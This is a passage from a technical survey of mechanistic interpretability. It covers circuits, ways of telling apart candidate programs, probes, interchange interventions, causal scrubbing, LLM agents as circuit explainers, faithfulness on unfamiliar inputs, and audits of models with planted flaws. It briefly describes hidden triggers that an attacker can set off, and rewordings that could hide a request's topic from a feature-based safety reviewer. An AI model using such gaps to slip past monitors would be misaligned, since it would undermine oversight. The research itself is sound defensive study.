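The pruning test is also fairly lenient. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant part with its average value, whereas a stricter test would use the values the part has on many other inputs. In early experiments, the circuits did much worse on the stricter test. Some parts inside the circuits also carried information in the exact size of their activations, so a description such as "active inside a string" would be incomplete.

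OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary of the research for a general audience, suggests reducing the compute needed by either extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones. Gao and colleagues also propose training a bridged model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, instead of everything a large model can do. That would take less compute, but nobody knows whether the resulting circuits would be small enough to understand.

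## Deciding between programs that behave alike

Researchers who use automata, decompiled code or sparse circuits to explain a network often find more than one plausible program for it. Some candidates compute different functions but agree on the inputs tried so far. Others compute the same function with different algorithms, so no input can distinguish them.

### Programs that differ on some inputs

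A depth tracker and a total counter are two ways of checking brackets of one type with no limit on depth. The depth tracker rejects a string if the depth ever falls below zero or doesn't end at zero. The total counter checks only that the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Both programs accept every balanced string and reject `(()`. They disagree on `)(`, which only the total counter accepts.

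The programs disagree on 210 of the 1,024 strings of ten brackets, so testing them on a random sample would soon reveal the difference. But if every invalid string in the test set has unequal totals, the programs agree on the whole set, however large it is. A network trained on a set like this could have learned either program.

Searching for strings on which the candidates disagree is therefore better than collecting more examples. A computer can run both programs on every string, shortest first, and here they first disagree on the sixth, `)(`. The researcher then runs the network on that string and on similar ones, such as `))((`, in case the network makes an unrelated mistake on one of them. If it rejects them all, the total counter is wrong. The depth tracker may still be wrong, because a network that compares totals and also checks that the first bracket is an opening one would differ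 from the depth tracker only on strings such as `())(`.

### Programs that agree on every input

The next two programs accept exactly the same strings:

```python
def forward(string):
    count = 0
    for symbol in string:
        count += 1 if symbol == "(" else -1
        if count < 0:
            return False
    return count == 0

def backward(string):
    count = 0
    for symbol in reversed(string):
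        count += 1 if symbol == ")" else -1
        if count < 0:
            return False
    return count == 0
```

If a string has as many opening brackets as closing brackets, any surplus of closing brackets in its last part equals the surplus of opening brackets in the part before it, so one count falls below zero only if the other does.

Only evidence from inside the model can distinguish these programs. Sometimes the architecture is enough. For example, a recurrent network that reads from left to right can't run the backward program, but a transformer whose positions can attend in both directions could run either.

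Reading the count from the network's activations may not distinguish the two networks. On a balanced string, the backward count at any bracket equals the forward count just before that bracket, so a researcher who looks only at balanced strings could find the depth in both. An interchange intervention, which sets part of the network to its value on another input, does distinguish them. For example, the researcher could run the network on `(())` but replace the count stored at the first bracket with its value from `)(()`.

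| Program | Count on `(())` | Count on `)(()` | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1 | −1 | Reject |
| Backward | 0 | 0 | Accept |

The experiment distinguishes between algorithms, just as a discriminating input distinguishes between functions. However, the researcher must know where the network stores the count.

### How many explanations fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list and test the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computes XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in several ways, for instance as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

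They followed both strategies that researchers use on larger networks. In the first, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that gives the right answers without the rest of the network, and then assign each neuron a logic gate that fits its activations. In the second, they start with an algorithm and look for neurons that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm's variables would.

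| Candidates | Criterion | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Perfect accuracy without the rest of the network | 85 |
| Interpretations per circuit | Each neuron's activations fit its gate | 536 on average |
| Algorithms | Perfect agreement after interchange interventions | Both of the 2 tested |
| Placements of those algorithms in the network | Same, leaving out redundant mappings | 159 |

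As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

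These counts overstate the number of rival algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise they added, so a gate has to match very little data. A sequence model can be tested on far more inputs, but it also has far more parts.

Scale doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of it in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. It argues that there are so many possible circuits that some must produce nearly the same output. The small difference between them doesn't change the model's answer if that answer scores well above the alternatives.

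*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models and found fewer alternatives when a model is confident, although the proof might lead one to expect more. The two results concern different kinds of circuit, so they don't strictly conflict, but the proof evidently doesn't predict how often alternatives occur in practice.

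### Plural explanations or stricter tests

Perhaps explanations don't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so.

This reply works when the explanations imply the same result for every possible experiment. Two circuits in different parts of a network usually imply different results when a researcher disables a neuron that belongs to only one of them. In such cases, several explanations may remain mainly because the tests were too weak to rule any of them out.

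Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to justify causally whatever it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out in their experiments. A worked example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why. A network copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit containing only B. They are equally simple, and neither is a full account of the network. Setting one node at a time reveals this:

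| Intervention | Network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Both nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the larger circuit predicts all four results. Pruning the network to the smallest circuit that reproduces its outputs would have discarded half of the mechanism.

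### When two networks share an algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks run the same algorithm without first identifying it. Researchers hope a surrogate and its target share an algorithm in this way. Sun and Toneva consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

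To apply it to networks P and Q, they create variants of each by altering parts outside the circuit responsible for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether two variants of P resemble each other more than one of them resembles a variant of Q, and repeat the check with P and Q exchanged. Two networks count as similar if a linear map can convert one's activations into the other's. After n rounds with s positive results, the score, called congruity, is

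1 − |s/n − 1|

If P and Q share an algorithm, each check is like a coin toss, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If variants always resemble their own network more than the other, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks built from the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

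They also compared language models on indirect object identification, where a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Other researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two, although a few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high.

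The method could help show that a program read from a small model also applies to a large one. But a researcher must know which parts of each network lie outside the circuit. The method also compares activations, which can contain information that never affects the output.

### Probes and ablations

When a researcher has a specific program in mind, several tests can show whether the network uses the program's variables. The weakest is a linear probe, which is trained to predict a variable from the activations. A flexible probe may succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to detect this. In a control task, every word receives a fixed random label. Because the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by learning them itself. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus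 its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a large probe recovers bracket depth with 97% accuracy and random labels with 90%, while a small one scores 95% and 40%. The small probe gives better evidence because its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 55 points against 7. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the control isn't comparable to the real task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy there is to memorise each word's label.

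If a probe fails to decode a variable at some layer, that is evidence against a program that needs the variable there, unless the network encodes it in a form the probe can't read. Successfully decoding the variable doesn't show that the network uses it.

Ablation, which removes a part or the information in it, can refute the claim that the network needs that part or the claim that the part is irrelevant. But backups can hide a part's role. In the network with two copies of X, disabling either copy alone does not change the output.

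The result also depends on whether researchers replace the missing activation with zero, the average value, or the value from a random input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a case in which zeros and values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) presents this sensitivity to reasonable choices of method as a general weakness of evidence about circuits.

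### Interchange interventions and flexible alignments

Interchange interventions are a stronger test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the program predicts. A low score refutes the claim that the chosen part plays the variable's role, but even a perfect score supports the program only for the swaps tried, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

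The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often look for it with distributed alignment search. This method trains an invertible map φ that converts the hidden state h into new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. The researcher swaps those coordinates and converts the result back with φ⁻¹.

Even a linear map can create a misleading match. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network whose three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and whose output is

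0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Normally only h₃ affects the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, swap in the value from its run on 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as we would expect if the network stored x along that direction. But the output changed because the swap activated h₂, which is zero on every ordinary input.

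Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues reject the label and regard such cases as facts about distributed representations. They also show that Makelov's criterion would classify h₃ itself as an illusion, which is a serious flaw in the criterion. The example is still a problem for anyone who wants to know how the network normally computes its output. Checking whether the swapped hidden state resembles any that the network reaches by itself would detect this problem.

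Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove more generally that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every input produces a different hidden state and that every layer can still lead to every output. The map can then, in effect, run the algorithm itself by identifying the input from the hidden state, working out the variable's value, and choosing a new hidden state that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts.

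They demonstrated this on indirect object identification with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a neural network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler task, however, accuracy for one of three algorithms stayed near 50% with every type of map, apparently because the neural network used as the map was too small.

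The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested an alignment on names that had not appeared in training, its accuracy was low. With linear maps, accuracy rose during training roughly as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, which is consistent with the maps detecting something the model has learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also compute part of the answer themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. A sensible control is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits that copy equally well, the match is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

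### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from an AI safety organisation, tests a whole hypothesis at once. The researcher writes the program as a graph of variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. An algorithm then works back from the output:

1. It picks a reference input.
2. Where the hypothesis assigns a variable to a part, it takes that part's activation from another input on which the variable has the same value.
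3. Where the hypothesis treats a part as irrelevant, it takes the activation from a random input.
4. It repeats this for the inputs to each part, and finally compares the network's performance with its normal performance.

If a unit stores only bracket depth, replacing its activation after `(` with its activation after `()(` should not affect the network's performance. If the network also uses something else about the string, such swaps will damage its performance. Causal scrubbing makes these swaps, so it can refute a program that leaves out information the network uses. A handful of interchange interventions might miss the omission. Redwood Research uses activations from other inputs because zeros and averages can put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

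They applied the method to a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets. This network effectively scans from right to left, like the backward program, but it tracks the proportion of opening brackets instead of a count. The initial hypothesis was that two attention heads compare the totals and a third checks that the string never closes more brackets than it has opened. The score was the share of loss recovered:

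1 − (scrubbed loss − normal loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

Shuffled loss is the network's loss when its answers are randomly reassigned among the strings. The hypothesis scored 88%. The score rose to 93% with the added claim that the first two heads also check whether the string begins with an opening bracket. The 88% score had not indicated that this check was missing. A more detailed version scored only 72%.

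These percentages can make results look better than they are, because the network is so confident that shuffling its answers gives a loss of 4.30. At 72%, the loss was 1.22, whereas assigning every string the same 26% chance of being balanced would give about 0.57. Comparing losses can also understate how well a confident network classifies strings, because each wrong answer adds so much to the loss. In another experiment, the scrubbed network had a loss of 0.56 but classified 87% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

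Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes cancellation, where the swaps improve the network's performance on some inputs and worsen it on others, leaving the average unchanged. Comparing results input by input would reveal this.

A vague hypothesis also passes too easily because the test doesn't check the steps that the hypothesis leaves out. If a single variable standing for "the string is balanced" covers the entire network, the forward and backward programs both pass. According to a comment on the same post, causal scrubbing can distinguish quicksort from mergesort only if the hypothesis breaks the algorithm into its separate steps.

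### A case study with hidden Markov models

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural and internal tests to study how language models predict the output of a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model has several hidden states. At each step it produces a symbol, with probabilities that depend on its current state, and then may switch to another state. The language model is given only the symbols and must predict the next one.

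They gave 12 language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences of symbols without any further training. The 75 configurations came from five levels of randomness in the switching, five in the printing, and alphabets of two, four or eight symbols. In most configurations, the language models' predictions approached the best possible ones as the sequence grew longer. Dai and colleagues compared these predictions with several known algorithms:

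- A linear n-gram predictor adds up a separate contribution from each of the last n symbols.
- A non-linear n-gram predictor gives a weight to each combination of the last n symbols.
- A spectral method uses the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples to keep a running estimate of the hidden mode.
- The Baum–Welch algorithm repeatedly re-estimates the machine's probabilities.

The comparison ruled out Baum–Welch because it did much better than the language models on short sequences. Each of the others matched the language models in some configurations but not all. Dai and colleagues then proved that a transformer can implement any of the three, so knowing the architecture doesn't help choose between them.

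They examined the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer model. They computed each algorithm's internal estimate at every position and trained a linear probe to recover it from the activations. To reduce the chance that the probe would find information the model doesn't use, they limited it to the directions in which the activations vary most. They then took pairs of sequences for which the algorithm's estimates differed and tried three interventions at a single layer and position: replacing the whole activation, replacing only the main directions, and making the smallest change that would move the probe's output to the new value. The smallest change is the strictest test, because replacing the whole activation also transfers everything else the model has computed there.

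Two configurations gave very different results. In one, the hidden mode changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so good predictions required evidence from many symbols. In the other, the latest symbol was almost enough to identify the mode.

The probes recovered bigram estimates, which depend only on the latest symbol, in both configurations. Changing these estimates strongly affected the model's predictions in the simple configuration but barely affected them in the noisy one. In the noisy configuration, changing the linear n-gram estimate, which is based on the last four symbols, had the strongest effect. Consistent with this, the model's predictions there matched the linear n-gram predictor after 64 symbols, while the bigram and spectral predictors still differed from the model after 4,096.

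In the simple configuration, all three estimates had strong effects, and all three algorithms eventually made nearly the same predictions. That configuration therefore could not distinguish the algorithms, much as balanced strings can't distinguish the depth tracker from the total counter.

The study also found information that the model did not use. In the noisy configuration, probes on the first three layers recovered the best possible estimate of the hidden mode, but even replacing the whole activation did not change the prediction as expected. Later layers presumably got the information from other positions. In OLMo-2-1B, which was worse at the task, the probe succeeded but every intervention failed.

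Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn an approximation based on a limited window of recent symbols rather than optimal inference. The evidence favours this over the rival algorithms they tested, but it doesn't establish a complete program. The most detailed interventions were on one model, no single algorithm matched the language models in every configuration, and an algorithm that nobody proposed might fit better.

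### Language models as investigators

Designing such experiments takes much expert work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do part of it. Their system, HYVE, receives a circuit and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs. For each component, it records activations, proposes a role, and writes and runs an experiment to test the proposal. If the experiment refutes the proposal, HYVE revises it, up to three times.

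The benchmark contains 84 small transformers with 163 components. They come from InterpBench, an existing collection whose makers compiled them from RASP programs and then retrained them to make their weights resemble those of naturally trained models. Khan and colleagues could therefore work out each component's role from the original program.

| Model running HYVE | Correct role category | Description score (0–1) | Task identified | Quality of test plan (0–2) | Code ran without error |
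|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

People rated the test plans for 17 of the components. On these, the three stronger models almost always based their proposals on what they had observed, but they had trouble with the later steps. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the proposal. Newer models have since appeared, and coding errors are probably the easiest of these failures to fix.

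Removing the testing stage lowered the share of tasks identified by 1 to 14 percentage points. The loss was small for some models because examples of inputs and outputs are often enough to identify the task. Claude Code, a general coding agent, identified as many tasks as HYVE on a subset of 31 when both used the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. An agent can therefore describe the right function without any evidence about the network's algorithm.

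Khan and colleagues also ran a harder test, on a circuit from an ordinary language model. They gave HYVE ten components that Llama 3 8B was thought to use to add three numbers, including some that appear important but have little causal effect. Claude explained eight correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that only correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

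## Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Researchers usually test a candidate program on the same kind of inputs they used to fit the surrogate. But an explanation is most useful for predicting what a network will do on inputs that nobody has tried, including those an attacker has chosen to make it fail. Fitting a surrogate on ordinary inputs does not train it to match the network on any others. If every string in the fitting data has at most ten levels of nesting, the surrogate's behaviour at the eleventh level has no effect on its training loss or its fidelity score.

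### What random tests can rule out

When a test on n independent random inputs finds no mismatch, the true mismatch rate p may still be above zero. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 inputs, the bound is about 0.1%. A surrogate that passes this test could still be wrong about 1,000 in every million inputs.

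Random sampling is enough for some purposes. A sample of 3,000 random strings of twenty brackets would almost certainly distinguish the depth counters with limits of two and three. But a network may also contain a trigger, a rare pattern that makes it behave differently, and an attacker who knows the trigger can set it off with a single string. If the trigger is one particular sequence of twenty brackets at the start of a string, it appears in one random string in 1,048,576. A sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3.1 million strings.

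The bound also holds only for the distribution from which the researcher drew the inputs. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) describe the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that could add random binary numbers 100 times longer than those in its training data. In later tests, it failed on sums with long carries. One carry affects the next only in columns where the two digits differ. In random numbers this happens half the time, so a given carry travels through twenty columns in a row only about once in a million cases. Papazov and colleagues also test their own networks on numbers that repeat a single digit, because random numbers are almost never so regular.

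### Simplified transformers on new brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified copy of a network still matches it on unfamiliar inputs. (Friedman also led the work on Transformer Programs.) They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They then prepared several test sets of 20,000 strings each:

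- **Familiar structures** have the same order of opening and closing brackets as some training string, but with different types. For example, `([])` and `{()}` share a structure.
- **New structures** have an order that never occurs in the training data.
- **Deeper strings** have up to twenty levels of nesting.

The networks had to choose the right type of closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. They were always right on familiar structures, almost always on new ones, and about 75% of the time on deeper strings. Their method resembled a known handwritten algorithm, in which the first layer computes the depth and the second layer's head uses that depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

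Friedman and colleagues simplified that second head in three ways. First, they used singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to the head's queries and keys on 1,000 training strings and kept only the first few of the 32 directions. Second, they used clustering, replacing each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster, much as some methods for extracting automata do with hidden states. Third, they used one-hot attention, which puts all the head's attention on the highest-scoring position and requires no data.

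| Simplification | On new structures | On deeper strings |
|---|---|---|
| SVD or clustering | Underestimates the original | Underestimates the original |
| One-hot attention | Matches the original | Slightly overestimates the original |

With four SVD directions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original on nearly all familiar structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave a different answer. A researcher who tested only familiar structures would have concluded that four directions explain the head.

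SVD keeps the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that matter most. In these networks, one prominent direction recorded whether the depth was odd or even, while finer differences between depths accounted for less of the variation. The coarse information was enough for familiar strings. On new structures, the simplified head tended to attend to a position an even number of places away from the correct one, as expected if it had kept the odd-or-even signal and lost some of the finer differences.

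On deeper strings, a version with eight directions made many of the same errors as the original at the shallower of these depths, but it also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. One possible reason is that the network represents deeper levels partly along directions that barely vary in the training data. Suppose the values along one direction range from −0.1 to 0.1 on training strings and from −3 to 3 on deeper ones. SVD fitted to the training strings will discard that direction because doing so adds almost no error on those strings, and the simplified network will then lack information it needs on deeper ones.

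Also fitting the simplification to deeper strings might help, but only if the researcher knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs to include. Friedman and colleagues add that SVD may drop an essential feature if it accounts for little variation, even when the data contain that feature.

One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. On deeper strings, the original head sometimes gave the correct bracket more attention than any other but spread the rest too widely. For instance, it might put 40% on the correct bracket and 30% on each of two brackets of another type, so the mixture favours the wrong type. The one-hot version would copy only from the correct bracket and get the answer right. "Attends to the matching bracket" is therefore accurate for ordinary strings but overstates how well the head works on deep ones, and an idealised program based on it would miss some of the network's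 failures.

### The same test on code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with transformers that predict the next character of a computer program. The transformers had four layers with four heads each, and learned from Java functions with up to three levels of nesting. They applied SVD to one head at a time and measured how often the simplified and original networks agreed on the characters that the original predicted correctly.

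Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions, but it did not clearly drop on Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in real code, unlike in random brackets, the surrounding text also helps predict which bracket comes next, so damage to one head matters less.

The gap was small when the network had to predict spaces or Java keywords, and larger when it had to predict closing brackets or words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which seemed to be an induction head, to 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. An average over all characters would mostly hide this damage.

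Simplified models do not always become less faithful on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman and colleagues also tested transformers that translated artificial commands such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. The simplified versions were as faithful on new combinations that used the verb "jump" as on familiar ones, but slightly less faithful on longer commands. All of these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps in faithfulness.

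### Paraphrases and replacement layers

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined the replacement layers that researchers use to explain language models. They tested transcoders, which reconstruct an MLP's output from a set of sparse features, and sparse autoencoders, which use a similar set to reconstruct the residual stream. Researchers often read the most active features as a description of what the model is computing. Ladner and Althoff argue that, for a robust model, this description should stay much the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.

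The experiment used three levels of paraphrase. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, a medium one replaced every content word before the word under study, and in a major one a language model rewrote the sentence. The Jaccard index measured the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after the change. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33. The table shows the average score over each model's layers.

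| Model | Replacement layer | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
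| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The losses that Ladner and Althoff emphasise, 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones, come from the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder. Most of the other replacement layers were much more stable.

These scores also describe the worst case that a search could find, which may be worse than the effect of any real paraphrase. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations produced by its paraphrases and noted the range of every coordinate. These ranges form a box, which they searched for the point with the least overlap. If two paraphrases have activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 coordinates, so most points in its boxes may not correspond to any text.

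One example uses a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" were related to biology. The permitted changes included replacing "someone" with "somebody", and the search found a point in the resulting box where none of these four features was still in the top eight. A safety reviewer who relied on the top eight might then miss what the request was about. But the example doesn't show that the reworded sentence itself would have this effect.

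The test is also confounded because GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases. When the features change as well, the replacement layer may be correctly reflecting a change in the model. Restricting the test to paraphrases that barely change the model's output probabilities would remove part of this confound, although the internal computation could still differ. High overlap can also be misleading, since a useless replacement layer that activated the same 20 features on every input would have perfect overlap.

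### Certifying the gap

A more direct test compares the replacement layer with the original on the same activations. For a transcoder, Ladner and Althoff define the gap as

δ* = max ‖MLP(h) − transcoder(h)‖∞

where the maximum covers every point h in the box, and the double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest error in any coordinate. For an autoencoder, h itself takes the place of MLP(h). A search for large errors gives a lower bound on δ*, since the true maximum is at least as large as any error it finds. A formal verifier gives an upper bound that no point in the box can exceed.

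The verifier works with whole ranges of values instead of single inputs. Suppose the original computes max(0, x), the transcoder computes 0.9 · max(0, x), and x lies between −1 and 2. The largest gap is 0.2, at x = 2. A crude verifier would bound the original's output between 0 and 2 and the transcoder's between 0 and 1.8, so it could certify only that the gap is at most 2. Ladner and Althoff's verifier approximates each nonlinear function by a linear one plus an error range. When it subtracts one output from the other, the parts that depend on the input in the same way cancel, which gives a tighter bound. The bound is always valid but may still be far above the true gap.

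For the autoencoder in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 for minor paraphrases, and 0.187 and 1.935 for major ones. In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. The lower bound grew too, so a loose verifier doesn't fully explain the increase.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder in GPT-2's layer 6 with a loss that penalises the range of possible errors across the box. This reduced the median certified bound by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. The median bound was still about 50, even though the boxes had a median radius of only 0.7, and for a quarter of the sentences the bound was above 870.

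Verification also guaranteed very little about which of the retrained autoencoder's features stay active. The verifier counts a feature as safe if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible value in the box. Only two or three of the top 20 passed. Ladner and Althoff think this is largely due to the fragility of the underlying model. The test is also strict, because it assumes all the other features can reach their highest values at once, even if no single point in the box allows this.

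These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. To certify a whole model, a verifier must show that every possible output of one block fits inside the next block's box. Ladner and Althoff have not done this, and report that their box at layer 6 of GPT-2 is about five times too small.

### Planted flaws in clinical models

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) measured how faithful surrogates were and whether the same audits found known faults. The audited models take a fixed list of 25 facts about a stroke patient, such as age and blood pressure. They are not sequence models, so the results apply to sequence models only by analogy.

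Liu and Yang trained eight clean models, four kinds for each of two outcomes. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary value, such as age 69. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited all 32 models three times each without knowing which were flawed. It could only submit inputs and read predictions. For each audit, it had to produce a surrogate formula and a list of problems, and a program evaluated both using rules Liu and Yang had fixed beforehand.

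The surrogates reproduced almost all the variation in the models' log-odds, with an average R² of 0.976. The audits found the planted flaw in 23 of the 24 flawed models (69 of 72 runs), and the three runs on each model always agreed.

| Kind of model | Average R² of the surrogates | Flawed copies identified |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 5 of 6 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 6 of 6 |
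| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 6 of 6 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 6 of 6 |

The audits found every flaw in the neural networks, even though the surrogates copied those models worst. They missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversals, which was in the kind of model that the surrogates copied best. One miss can't establish a trend, but it shows that a surrogate's overall fidelity is a poor guide to whether an audit has found the model's flaws.

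A surrogate can have a high R² and still omit the flaw an auditor needs to know about. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 2, and a flaw shifts the log-odds of 6% of patients by 1. A surrogate that matches the model perfectly except for this flaw has a mean squared error of 0.06, so its R² is 1 − 0.06/2, or 0.97.

The audits also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described something real but small, typically a minor step in a tree-based model, whose predictions consist of steps anyway. Another 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. Clean models received an average of 17 reports per run. The order of the list helped, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

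Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds of flaw to look for, and the instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds. The flaws were also fairly common, with all but one changing the predictions for at least 6% of patients. The exception affected 1%, or about 30 patients in a random sample of 3,000. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether such an audit would find a rare trigger or an unexpected kind of flaw.

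### Random tests, searches and proofs

A researcher can compare a program with a network by testing random inputs, searching for disagreements, or trying to prove there are none.

| Method | What a clean result guarantees | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | A limit on the mismatch rate for inputs of the same kind | Any model that the researcher can query |
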